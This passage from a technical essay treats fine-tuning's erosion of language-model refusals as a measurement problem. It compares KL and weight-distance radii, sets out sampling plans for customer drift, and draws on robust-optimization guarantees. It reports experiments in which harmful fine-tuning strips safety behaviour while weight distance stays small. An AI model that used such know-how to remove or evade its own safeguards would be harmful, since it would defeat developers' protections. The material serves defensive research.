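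It also fails over long distances, where the curvature changes. The KL formula has the same weakness. In the two-outcome example, going from 95% to 80% refusal takes a shift of 1.56 in the logits, for which the quadratic formula predicts 0.058 nats, but the true figure is 0.140. Shiromani tested how far along real updates the square law stayed accurate to within roughly 40%. Most of the reinforcement learning and preference updates tested stayed within that margin throughout, but Tülu-3's preference update did so for only 30% of its length. For Olmo-3's supervised fine-tuning, the law held for only the first 3% of the update on one of the two test texts, up to a displacement of about 0.5%.

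Yang, Tao and colleagues apply their bound to a small part of the model. In their tests, changes to fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the safety loss, so they flatten the loss around those neurons and leave the rest freer to learn. This is an efficient way to train, but a radius calculated from the curvature around those neurons covers only changes to them, and a customer's fine-tuning can change other neurons too.

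### Losing safety without moving away

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether staying close in weight space preserves safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples and added a penalty on the Euclidean distance from the safe model's weights. At step 60 the distance was 0.90, and a classifier judged 8% of the model's responses to unseen harmful requests to be harmful. At step 600 the distance was 0.88 and the harmful share was 73%. The optimizer had found weights that were much less safe but about as far from the original.

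The same model moved by more than 2 when trained without any penalty on 500 harmless examples of sentiment classification. A weight radius large enough to allow this training would therefore easily contain the harmful model. The experiment doesn't rule out that the model would have stayed safe within some radius well below 0.9, but a limit that tight would exclude the sentiment training.

Activation drift was no better as a measure of reach. With a penalty on changes in activations across all layers, the average drift stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480, while the harmful share rose from 12% to 59%. Again, ordinary training on harmless data had produced more drift than this.

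Lu and colleagues did not report KL, but their harmful shares set a minimum for it. Moving from 8% harmful responses to 73% takes at least

$$0.27\,\ln\frac{0.27}{0.92}+0.73\,\ln\frac{0.73}{0.08}=1.28\ \text{nats}$$

per response, on average over those requests. Anyone comparing the two models' outputs on harmful prompts would have found a large change where the weight distance showed almost none. The defence that Lu and colleagues propose fits this. It holds the model's last internal state before the output in place on a few harmful prompts and leaves the other weights free to adapt. With a tenth of the training data harmful, it kept the harmful share at 5.7% on average over four tasks, compared with 70.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. The provider must control the training to use it, so it suits hosted fine-tuning only.

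### Matching the unit to the actor

For the adapting customer, KL between outputs is the best unit. A developer can measure it on the customer's task and separately on harmful prompts. Most of the runs that Sabbaghi and colleagues examined stayed within about 0.3 nats per token on the task. KL on harmful prompts gives a lower bound on the refusal rate, and measuring it matters even more for the careless customer, whose few harmful examples may barely affect the total weight distance or the average KL.

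In hosted fine-tuning, the provider has the weights from before and after training, so it can measure reach in both relative displacement and KL. Relative displacement takes little compute to track at every step and can serve as an alarm, though a low value is weak evidence that the model is still safe. After the job, the provider can measure the KL between the two models on a fixed set of harmful prompts. If the KL is too high, the provider can refuse to serve the new model or apply only part of the weight change. A provider that applies part of the change should measure KL again, because the square law relating KL to the size of the change does not hold for larger changes.

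With open weights, a developer can make the same comparison on published fine-tuned copies and on its own sample jobs, but it can't measure private copies. Relative displacement is still useful within the developer's own training program if that program disturbs the weights directly. The developer then has to measure how much KL a given displacement produces at its own checkpoint, in harmful directions as well as random ones.

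The natural unit for an attacker's reach is training steps, together with the batch size and the cost of each step. A KL radius large enough to include a fully compliant model protects nothing. But if refusals survived a certain number of steps at the most damaging settings tested, the developer can estimate what an attack would cost.

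## Measuring how far ordinary fine-tuning moves a model

To base a radius on customers' drift, a developer has to measure that drift. Sabbaghi and colleagues did this most directly, by fine-tuning safety-trained models under many settings and recording how far the outputs moved. Most of their runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from the starting model. This range is a reasonable first estimate, but it comes from a few models and two datasets. Claiming that a radius covers 95% or 99% of customers requires a different kind of sample.

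### The 48 settings

The range comes from two experiments.

| | Five models | 48 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights; Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B |
| Downstream data | GSM8K | GSM8K or Alpaca |
| Weights trained | All, or LoRA | All, or LoRA at rank 16 or 32 |
| Learning rates | 0.000001, 0.000006 and 0.00006 | 0.000001 to 0.0001 |
| Passes through the data | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

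In the five-model experiment, training did not penalize movement away from the original model. Safety and helpfulness both fell as KL grew, and the larger models lost less of each. At around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed in all five. For the second experiment, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested 48 of the possible combinations of settings. Most produced a KL between 0.02 and 0.3, and helpfulness again collapsed beyond 0.3. They concluded that anyone who wants a usable model will stay within that distance, so the assumed set need not extend further.

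A drift of 0.3 nats per token adds up to 30 nats over a 100-token response, ten times the 3.00 nats that separate the example model from total compliance. At 0.02 nats per token, the total is 2 nats, which only guarantees a refusal rate of at least about 18%. These guarantees would apply to harmful prompts if the models drifted as much on them as on the measured prompts. Sabbaghi and colleagues do not clearly state which prompts they measured KL on, so their range does not establish how far the models moved on harmful requests.

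### Whether useful models stay within 0.3 nats

The best evidence for a boundary at 0.3 is that helpfulness broke down at about the same point in models from 3 to 32 billion weights. However, the tasks, Alpaca and GSM8K, were narrow. Both consist of fairly short English answers and require little new knowledge. A customer who teaches a model another language or a specialist field may need to move it further. In their separate experiment on code, Sabbaghi and colleagues switched to LoRA after training all the weights greatly reduced mathematical accuracy, but a customer who only wanted a coding model might have accepted that loss.

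The helpfulness score also measures only one kind of usefulness. It came from a single reward model with 8 billion weights, while customers judge a model by how well it does the task they need. After GSM8K training, one of the safety-trained Mistral models rose from 48.4% to 55.5% on mathematics and fell from 32.3% to 24.4% on HumanEval, a coding test. A mathematics tutoring company would probably consider that a success despite the lower coding score.

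The point at which helpfulness collapses depends on more than KL. When Sabbaghi and colleagues raised the learning rate for Alpaca from 0.000001 to 0.00001, KL ended slightly higher but helpfulness dropped sharply. So a KL of 0.3 may be where these particular recipes damage a model, and a gentler recipe might reach a higher KL without harm.

An attacker may accept a damaged model, although damage does limit attacks somewhat. When Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned the model that Tamirisa and colleagues had hardened against tampering, its helpfulness score fell to about 0.1. Its harmfulness score fell too, because a broken model also answers harmful requests poorly. But an attacker needs coherent answers on only one subject, and a model can still give those after its general helpfulness score collapses. The 0.3 figure is therefore evidence about customers and should not be used as a limit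 on attackers.

### How well KL predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that KL drift on the task a model is fine-tuned on predicts damage elsewhere. This would be useful because a customer's task is usually the easiest place to measure KL. Besides the small digit-recognition network, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings, and tested each result on six unrelated benchmarks. KL on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models, and the fit was much closer for the digit network.

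The digit experiment also tested whether KL determined how much the network forgot. The network only had to classify digits as odd or even, so many different labels counted as correct. Supervised training on the correct labels closest in KL to the network's original answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. For the language models, the evidence is mainly a correlation, and none of the six benchmarks tested refusals.

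In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights to follow precise instructions, answer general-knowledge questions and solve Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They measured forgetting as the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, including two safety tests. Its correlation with KL was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation.

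| Model and training | Task | KL, in nats | Accuracy lost elsewhere, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised on its own correct answers | General knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised on a larger model's answers | General knowledge | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, reinforcement learning | Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, supervised on a larger model's answers | Countdown | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |

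One run moved 70.6 nats and lost nothing, while another moved 3.0 nats and lost 14 points. These figures are too large to be per-token averages, so they are probably totals over whole responses, which may be much longer for Countdown. Pooling tasks with such different totals would weaken any correlation. But even between the two Qwen runs, which share a task, the one with the larger KL lost less. KL on the customer's task is therefore a rough warning of damage elsewhere and cannot replace a measurement on harmful prompts.

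The Countdown result also counts against a firm boundary at 0.3 nats per token. If 1,254.7 nats is a total, the run moved the model further than that unless its responses averaged over 4,000 tokens. The same kind of training raised Countdown accuracy by 10.4 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 25.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B, so a customer who cared only about the puzzle could have been satisfied with it. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues computed KL with the original model first, which gives high values when the tuned model rarely gives the original's usual answers.

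The evidence on model size also conflicts. The larger models in Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiment forgot less, but Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights when they trained them on chemistry. A developer should not assume that a smaller radius is enough for a large model.

### Why reinforcement learning moves a model less

Both groups found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the Countdown puzzle, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on it by 25.5 points but lowered accuracy on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points without lowering accuracy on the other tasks.

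Reinforcement learning tends to move a model less than supervised training because it trains the model on answers it has just written itself, known as on-policy data. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a short style 60% of the time, correctly in a long style 10% of the time, and wrongly 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness can remove the wrong answers and keep the other two in proportion, at 85.7% and 14.3%. The resulting model is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, from the original. Supervised training on a dataset of correct answers written entirely in the long style moves the model towards using that style every time, which is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, from the original. This is more than six times as far, even though both models always answer correctly.

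Shenfeld and colleagues prove that removing the wrong answers in this way gives the always-correct distribution closest in KL to the original model's. They also prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct model under conditions that neural networks only approximate. In their experiments, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers stayed about as close to the original model as full reinforcement learning did. A method that used another model's wrong answers as negative examples drifted like supervised training, so learning from mistakes does not explain reinforcement learning's small drift.

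Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, which would be a simpler explanation. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and saw a similar balance of gains and losses, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They also found that a model forgets much less during supervised training if it writes new answers at the start of each pass through the data, but not if it writes them only once, before training begins.

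This protection has limits. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. When Sabbaghi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make safety-trained models more helpful, the models wrote longer responses and answered harmful requests in more detail. A sample of customers' jobs should therefore include both kinds of training in the proportions customers use, because a sample with only reinforcement learning would probably understate the drift.

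### How harmless training can bend towards safety

Harmless training damages safety even though, in a model with billions of weights, an update for an unrelated task should almost never point in the few directions that affect refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this happens because an update can start out pointing away from those directions and then curve towards them.

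Let g be the slope of the customer's training loss at the released weights, G the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, and t the amount of training so far. Following the slope downhill changes the weights by

$$\Delta(t)\;\approx\;-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,G g$$

The first term is the initial direction, and the second is the change in direction caused by curvature. For small changes, the harm to safety is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix computed on safety-related text. F is large in only a few directions, which are the harmful ones. If g has no component in them, the first term does no harm, but Gg can still have one. Movement in the harmful directions then grows with t² and harm grows with its square, t⁴, so doubling the length of a run multiplies the harm by 16. Doubling would multiply it by only 4 if g itself pointed in a harmful direction, because harm would then grow with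 t².

Springer and colleagues prove that harm grows at least this fast early in training, assuming that the bend into the harmful directions is strong enough and that the released model already matches the ideal responses on the safety text. The bound is uninformative until the bend outweighs any small component of g in the harmful directions, and it no longer applies once higher-order terms matter. So the theorem doesn't prove that every long run eventually destroys a model's refusals.

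Their main experiments test other parts of the theory. They confirmed that F is large in only a few directions and built a score for how much a finished update overlaps with those directions. When they trained all the weights, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones, but it did not clearly predict harm for LoRA. The damage varied a great deal. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, training on 100 GSM8K problems raised Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.42 with all weights trained and to 3.63 with LoRA. The same problems moved Llama-3.2-3B from 1.11 to 1.38 with all weights trained and to 1.10 with LoRA.

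Drift is best measured over the full length of each job, because if the t⁴ prediction holds, a test that stops halfway records only a sixteenth of the final harm. Recording KL on harmful prompts at several points in each run would show how fast it grows for the developer's own model.

### What released models show

Anyone can also estimate drift from published models by comparing a derivative with its parent. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured the cosine between the two sets of weights for thirteen official pairs of models with up to 8 billion weights. The cosine was at least 0.99 for the general-purpose chat models and their earlier stages, and between 0.20 and 0.60 for three models specialized in mathematics or code. If the two sets of weights have equal norms, a cosine c corresponds to a relative displacement of √(2(1 − c)), which is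 at most about 14% for the chat models and 89% to 126% for the specialists.

The specialist models were trained on far more data than most customers have, so they show how far a large adaptation can move a model. The thirteen pairs are weak evidence about customers' fine-tuning, because all of them come from the original developers and most start from a base model with no safety training.

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, studied three medical models and found that each stayed close to the model it was fine-tuned from. The two sets of weights had high cosine similarity, and largely the same internal units were active when the models processed medical papers. Only MediPhi started from a chat model. The other two started from base models, which had no refusal behavior for fine-tuning to remove.

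Neither study measured KL. A developer can download derivatives and measure it directly, but should first check which model each one was trained from. Altaf found that one released OLMo 2 checkpoint had a cosine of 0.00 with the main version of its supposed parent, but 0.995 with an earlier branch of the base model.

### Building a drift sample

A developer estimating how far its customers will move a model first has to decide how to weight their fine-tuning jobs. If each job counts once, a student's experiment matters as much as a product with a million users. A hosted provider can correct this by sampling jobs from its records with probability proportional to the number of requests each tuned model later served. If support chat accounts for 60% of requests, summarizing for 30% and coding for 10%, a sample of 300 jobs would contain about 180 for support chat, 90 for summarizing and 30 for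 coding. An open-weight developer can use download counts of public derivatives as a rough substitute and interview companies that keep their tuned models private.

The developer should draw jobs at random, with replacement and in proportion to use, so that every run in the sample can be given equal weight afterwards. If a job comes up twice, the developer should run it again with a new random seed. Each run should use the customer's own data, including any harmful examples, and follow the customer's learning rate, training method and stopping rule. Each run must start from the model the developer plans to release, because the same job can move two models by different amounts.

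Each tuned model then needs KL measured on at least two sets of prompts. Held-out prompts from the customer's task show how far the model moved on that task. A fixed set of harmful prompts, spread over the subjects the model should refuse, shows how far it moved where the safeguard matters. A third set, of ordinary chat prompts, can help detect general damage. The developer should keep the three results separate.

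With the modified model first, the developer samples responses from that model and scores every token under both. For N responses, where y_{i,t} is token t of response i, the estimate is

$$\hat D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\ln\frac{\pi_{\theta'}(y_{i,t}\mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens})}{\pi_{\theta}(y_{i,t}\mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens})}$$

The inner sum gives a total per response, which a developer needs to guarantee a refusal rate. Dividing each total by the response's length before averaging gives a per-token figure to compare with published results. The responses must be sampled from the model's full distribution, because always taking the most likely token would bias the estimate.

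### How many runs the developer needs

The calculation assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their drifts, including the next customer's, is equally likely. The next run is then as likely as any other to have the largest drift, so after 48 runs it has a 1/49 chance, or about 2%, of exceeding them all.

That 2% is an average over all the samples a developer might have drawn. A particular sample might miss the customers who move the model furthest, and the developer would not know. To guard against this, the developer can calculate the probability that every run fell within the lowest 99% of the population. For n independent runs this is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. After 299 runs, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the population would move the model no further than the largest drift measured.

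| Runs | Chance that the next run exceeds the largest | Share of the population covered, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.0% | 93.9% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 95.0% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 97.0% |
| 299 | 0.33% | 99.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.033% | 99.9% |

At the earlier estimate of two cents a step for a 7-billion-weight model, 299 jobs of 500 steps would cost about $3,000, plus the cost of measuring KL. This is cheap compared with training the model, though collecting realistic customer data could cost much more. A radius set at the largest drift depends heavily on one run. The developer can use the second-largest drift instead, but then needs 473 runs for the same 99% coverage and 95% confidence. If the developer limits both task KL and harmful-prompt KL, a new job is more likely to exceed at least one limit. The chance is at most 2/(n + 1) if each limit is the largest value in a sample of n runs.

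None of these figures apply to the 48 settings that Sabbaghi and colleagues tested, because they chose the settings to span a range of learning rates and training methods rather than sampling them from customers' jobs. Adding ten runs at the highest learning rate would raise the share of runs above 0.3 nats, and removing that learning rate would lower it, without any change in what customers do. The 48 runs also share two datasets and one base model. If the dataset accounts for most of the variation in drift, the runs give little more information than two draws, and the chance that a new customer's dataset causes more drift than both is 1/3 rather than 1/49. The 1/3 also assumes that the two datasets were drawn at random, but researchers chose Alpaca and GSM8K partly because earlier studies had used them.

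## What a limited budget of protection guarantees

After estimating drift, a developer has to decide how pessimistic to be about the changes within that distance. The most cautious assumption is that everything that can change does so at once, in the most harmful way. Researchers in robust optimization have studied since the 1970s how much smaller the assumed set of changes can be. It can be far smaller when there are many independent uncertainties, but a hostile fine-tuner breaks that independence.

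### Everything at its worst

Robust optimization developed around linear programming. In a linear program, someone chooses quantities to get the best total without exceeding fixed limits, and every total is a weighted sum. Suppose a shipper loads crates onto a truck that can carry 4,000 kg. Each crate has a nominal weight of 20 kg but may weigh anything from 18 to 22 kg. A shipper who trusts the nominal weight loads 200 crates and overloads the truck about half the time.

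In 1973 A. L. Soyster published the first robust version of such a problem, in which every uncertain number takes its worst value. The shipper then counts each crate as 22 kg and loads 181. The truck can never be overloaded, but it carries 9.5% fewer crates.

Ignoring uncertainty can do much more harm than that. In *Robust optimization* (2002), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski randomly changed the less certain coefficients of 90 standard linear programs by 0.01%. In 13 of the programs, the ordinary solution then broke some limit by more than 50%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had already reported in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000) that the robust solutions, which protect against such changes, lost almost nothing in optimality.

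### Ellipsoids

If the errors are random, they will almost never all take their worst values together. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore replaced Soyster's box of possible values with an ellipsoid, which leaves out the corners where many errors are extreme at once. Let x_j be the chosen quantities, a_j their nominal coefficients, â_j the largest possible error in each coefficient, and b the limit. The protected constraint is

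$$\sum_j a_jx_j+\Omega\sqrt{\sum_j \hat a_j^2x_j^2}\;\le\;b$$

The second term is a safety margin, and Ω sets its size. If the errors are independent, bounded and zero on average, the probability of breaking the limit is at most exp(−Ω²/2), however many coefficients there are. An Ω of 3.03 lowers this bound to 1%. For n crates the margin is 2 × 3.03 × √n kg, so the shipper can load 195 crates. Soyster's margin is 2n kg, which grows much faster.

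The 2002 paper also compares the two sets on an antenna made of 40 rings. The designer chooses how strongly to amplify each ring and wants little sensitivity in unwanted directions. Both robust designs allow for amplification errors of up to 0.1%. The table shows the sensitivity in unwanted directions over 100 random trials.

| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
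| Nominal | 0.018 | 97–536 | 2,469–11,552 |
| Every error at its worst | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108–0.115 |
| Ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.065–0.066 | 0.066–0.071 |

The ellipsoid design has 41% less unwanted sensitivity than the fully protected one and holds up almost as well under errors 20 times larger than planned. But Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that an ellipsoid is justified only when there are strong reasons to believe the errors are random and that extreme ones are rare.

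An ellipsoid can give a strong guarantee even if it contains none of the possible outcomes. In Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, an investor divides $1 among n shares, and each share's return lands at either the top or the bottom of its range. Measured as a fraction of its maximum, every deviation is then 1 or −1, so the squared deviations add up to n. The ellipsoid contains only outcomes for which this sum is at most Ω². With Ω = 6 and more than 36 shares, it contains no possible outcome, yet the probability that the portfolio falls short of its guaranteed value is below one in ten million. This works because the investor needs protection only for the portfolio's total, where gains and losses partly cancel. The guarantee therefore differs from coverage of sampled fine-tuning runs, which counts how many runs fall inside the set.

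### A budget for how much can go wrong

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, proposed a set that keeps the problem linear. The designer picks a budget of uncertainty Γ between 0 and n, and requires

$$\sum_j a_jx_j+\max_{\delta}\sum_j\delta_j\,\hat a_j|x_j|\;\le\;b,\qquad 0\le\delta_j\le1,\quad\sum_j\delta_j\le\Gamma$$

Here δ_j is the error in coefficient j as a fraction of its largest possible error. The designer can easily find the worst case by ranking the products â_j|x_j|, counting the largest ones in full until the budget runs out, and counting the next one in part if Γ is not a whole number. Γ = 0 gives the nominal problem and Γ = n gives Soyster's.

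The constraint carries two guarantees. If the fractions add up to no more than Γ, the solution stays within the limit for certain, whatever caused the errors. If the errors are instead independent and symmetric around zero, any number of coefficients may deviate, and the probability of breaking the limit is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\Gamma^2}{2n}\right)$$

The crate example shows where the formula comes from. The budget allows for Γ crates that are each 2 kg too heavy, a margin of 2Γ kg. If every crate is exactly 2 kg too heavy or too light at random, the total error has a standard deviation of 2√n kg, so the margin equals Γ/√n standard deviations. Substituting that for Ω in the ellipsoid's bound gives the formula. *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet, 2021) recovers both bounds with one method. If k is the shortest distance a set reaches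 in any direction, the probability is at most exp(−k²/2).

Bertsimas and Sim also derived a sharper bound from coin-flip probabilities. Their table gives the budget needed to keep the probability of violation at 1%.

| Uncertain coefficients | Γ from the exponential bound | Γ from the sharper bound | Share of the coefficients, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
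| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

With five coefficients, the shipper has to plan for all five at their worst, because five fair coins all land on the unlucky side once in 32 tries, or 3.1% of the time. With 200, the shipper can plan for only 33.9 crates at their heaviest and load 196, giving up 2% of the nominal load instead of 9.5%.

Their experiments show a similar benefit. In one, they chose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit (a knapsack problem) from 200 items whose weights could each be off by 10%. Full protection lowered the value of the chosen items by 5.5%, from 5,592 to 5,283. A budget of 36.8 lowered it by only 1.54% and kept the probability of exceeding the weight limit below 0.6%.

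"The Price of Robustness" also reuses Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's portfolio problem with 150 shares, in which the shares with higher expected returns are riskier. With no protection, the best plan is to put everything into the riskiest share, which gains 20% on average but loses 9% half the time. A budget of 20 spreads the money over all 150 shares. The expected gain falls to 16.8%, and the standard deviation of the portfolio's value falls from 0.289 to 0.013 per dollar. Full protection assumes that every share does its worst at once, in which case spreading the money doesn't help. The investor therefore puts everything into the safest share and expects to gain 15%, but the portfolio's value varies more than with a budget of 20. Assuming a stronger opponent can thus change the kind of solution as well as reduce its expected return.

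A budgeted set may also work better than an ellipsoidal one when the designer has misjudged the uncertainty. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, built portfolios of ten assets from 300 months of returns. When future returns followed the historical pattern, the ellipsoidal portfolios were close to optimal and the budgeted ones were often too cautious. After random changes of up to 2% in the returns, the budgeted portfolios performed almost exactly as before, while the ellipsoidal ones did noticeably worse.

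### When extra budget buys nothing

The best portfolio in the 150-share problem is the same for every budget between about 17 and 40. Over that range, a larger budget only lowers the return that the investor can guarantee. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh, 2019) studies this effect where the uncertain quantity is a resource, such as the wind power available to an electricity grid. The grid operator incurs a penalty for wind power the grid cannot use. A larger budget allows for stronger wind, but once the wind exceeds what the grid can absorb, the operator's plan stops changing and only the calculated penalty grows. The paper's method therefore first finds the range of wind that can affect the plan, then protects against the worst case within it.

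A developer could look for a similar threshold by training at several radii. In a neural network, though, protection may fall past the threshold instead of levelling off. In Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiment on preserving mathematical skill, the largest radius protected less than a middle one.

Γ can also be too large because the designer calculated it from the wrong number of coefficients. Poss (2013), in *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty*, points out that many solutions use only a small part of what is available. A delivery route, for example, might use 100 of a network's 2,000 roads. The table gives a budget of 105 for 2,000 uncertain travel times. This is more than the route's 100 roads, so the route gets full protection, just as it would without the probability bound.

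Poss's remedy, introduced in *Robust combinatorial optimization with variable budgeted uncertainty* (2012), is to let the budget depend on how many items the solution uses. For a solution with m items and an acceptable violation probability ε, the exponential bound gives

$$\Gamma(m)=\sqrt{2m\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

For 100 roads and ε = 1%, this is 30.3, with the same probabilistic guarantee. In tests on knapsack problems, the variable budget reduced the price of robustness by 18% on average. In Poss's later tests on shortest paths and network design, it lowered total costs by anywhere from less than 1% to 40%.

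The same caution applies to a model with billions of weights. Yang, Tao and colleagues found that the worst-case safety loss depends mainly on a small share of neurons, and refusals may too. A budget calculated from the total number of weights could then exceed the number of weights that matter for refusals.

### What happens when the errors are coordinated

The discount exists because independent errors partly cancel. The errors of 196 crates could add up to 392 kg, but their standard deviation is at most 28 kg, and the truck has 80 kg to spare. If somebody selects the crates to overload the truck, all 196 can weigh 22 kg, which puts the load 312 kg over the limit. The 1% figure does not apply in that case, and only the 181-crate load is safe.

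Much weaker coordination also makes overloading more likely. Suppose each crate is 2 kg too heavy or too light, and a shared cause, such as one badly adjusted packing machine, gives every pair of errors a correlation of 0.05. If the total follows a bell curve, the chance of overloading the truck with 196 crates rises from about 0.2% to about 19%. The chance is similar, about 22%, if the errors are independent but not symmetric, so that the average crate weighs 20.3 kg.

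In their 2021 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any dependence between the errors. It divides the exponent by the number of uncertain coefficients, so for a budgeted set it becomes exp(−Γ²/2n²). With n = 200 and Γ = 33.9, it limits the probability of breaking the limit only to 98.6%, which is too weak to be useful. Lowering the bound to 1% would take a Γ of about 3n, but Γ = n already covers every possible error.

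Fine-tuning coordinates changes in the weights even when nobody intends harm, because every update moves all the trainable weights to lower the same loss. If the errors in 7 billion weights were independent and acted on a single linear constraint, a budget of about 195,000, or 0.003% of the number of weights, would keep the violation probability at 1%. That figure is misleading because, in Shiromani's leverage measurements, a real training update can affect the outputs thousands of times more than independent random changes of the same size. A developer should therefore not apply the probabilistic bound to individual weights, whoever does the fine-tuning.

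A probability can still describe ordinary drift if it is taken over whole jobs. A customer adapting the model isn't targeting its refusals, so the harm from a randomly chosen job is partly a matter of chance, and one customer's job has little influence on another's. An attacker, however, chooses the harmful direction deliberately and can repeat it every time. Bertsimas and colleagues note that when the uncertainty isn't random, protecting against a fixed set of possibilities may be the only reasonable approach.

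The deterministic guarantee still holds against an attacker if something, such as a hosted provider's cap, keeps the attacker within the budget. With open weights, a Γ chosen for its 1% violation rate among customers doesn't predict how much an attacker will change.

### Sets built from data

Robust optimization researchers have also built assumed sets from observations. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2013) starts with past cases and uses a statistical test to rule out probability distributions that fit them poorly. It then builds a set such that any solution protected against all of it breaks its limit with probability at most ε under every remaining distribution. Like the coverage figures for sampled runs, the guarantee has two percentages. For example, a designer can have 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 1%.

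Some of these sets are built from complete observations, so they can capture correlations between coefficients and do not require the coefficients to be independent. The observations must still be drawn independently from the same distribution as future cases. Customers' jobs meet this condition only roughly, since many customers copy the same public recipe or train on the same popular dataset. Attacks do not meet it, because attackers respond to the safeguard.

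Another approach is to skip the set and require the solution to work in every sampled case. This takes many samples when the designer has many quantities to choose. With 200 quantities, an early bound quoted by Bertsimas and colleagues in 2021 requires about 213,000 samples for 95% confidence in a 1% violation rate. Later work has lowered the requirement, but it still grows with the size of the problem. For 7 billion weights, the early bound would require over 7 trillion samples. The 299 runs were enough for coverage because they were used only to set one threshold for a finished model. If a developer trains a model to withstand 299 particular runs, those runs no longer guarantee coverage for the new model, and the developer has to draw fresh ones.

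Budgeted uncertainty sets are over 20 years old, but according to *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng, 2026), nobody had offered a principled way to build one from data with a performance guarantee. The paper's method fits a budgeted set around the observed cases and calculates how much the set and the observed cases would each have to expand to cover the other. In one example the two factors are 1.18 and 1.32, so planning with the fitted set costs at most 1.56 times as much, in the worst observed case, as the best plan for the observations. This guarantee concerns past cases and gives no probability for future ones.

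### What carries over to neural networks

A developer can likewise protect against only some attacks, state exactly which ones, and measure the resulting loss in nominal performance. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) lists among the field's basic assumptions that decision makers are responsible for the consequences only when the data fall within the set they specified. A developer who publishes a radius makes the same kind of promise, which helps users only if the radius matches what they do.

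The guide also describes how to avoid losing more performance than necessary. Several solutions can have the same worst-case performance but differ in normal conditions, and a method that optimizes only the worst case may pick a poor one. The guide recommends optimizing again for normal conditions while keeping the worst case at least as good. For a safety-trained model, this would mean improving helpfulness without lowering the guaranteed refusal rate.

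The formulas do not apply to neural networks, because they depend on linearity. In a linear constraint, an error of 2 kg has twice the effect of an error of 1 kg, and the effects of separate errors add up, so ranking the products â_j|x_j| finds the worst case. In a neural network, the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others. Peng and colleagues found that refusals can hold steady over some distance in weight space and then collapse, so a developer can't predict the damage from a large change by adding up the damage from small ones.

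The 2021 results extend to nonlinear constraints if the harm is a concave function of the errors (roughly, if it levels off as they grow). When harm accelerates instead, even mildly, the constraint generally can't be reformulated both exactly and efficiently. The safety loss usually accelerates this way near a well-trained model. The quadratic formula for a safe weight radius is a solvable special case, but it holds only over short distances.

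When no exact reformulation exists, Gorissen and colleagues recommend an adversarial procedure. The designer solves the problem for the nominal case, searches the set for the case that breaks the solution worst, adds it to the cases the solution must handle, and solves again, repeating until no case in the set breaks the solution. This often takes only a few rounds. A developer can imitate this by repeatedly attacking and retraining a model, but both steps are then approximate. A successful attack proves that the model is not safe throughout the set, but a failed one proves little because a better search might have found a harmful modification.

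Some of the linear structure returns if the developer defines the assumed set over response probabilities instead of weights. A model's expected reward is a weighted sum of those probabilities, and the lowest value of such a sum within a KL ball has an exact formula.

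## Training against every model within a KL distance

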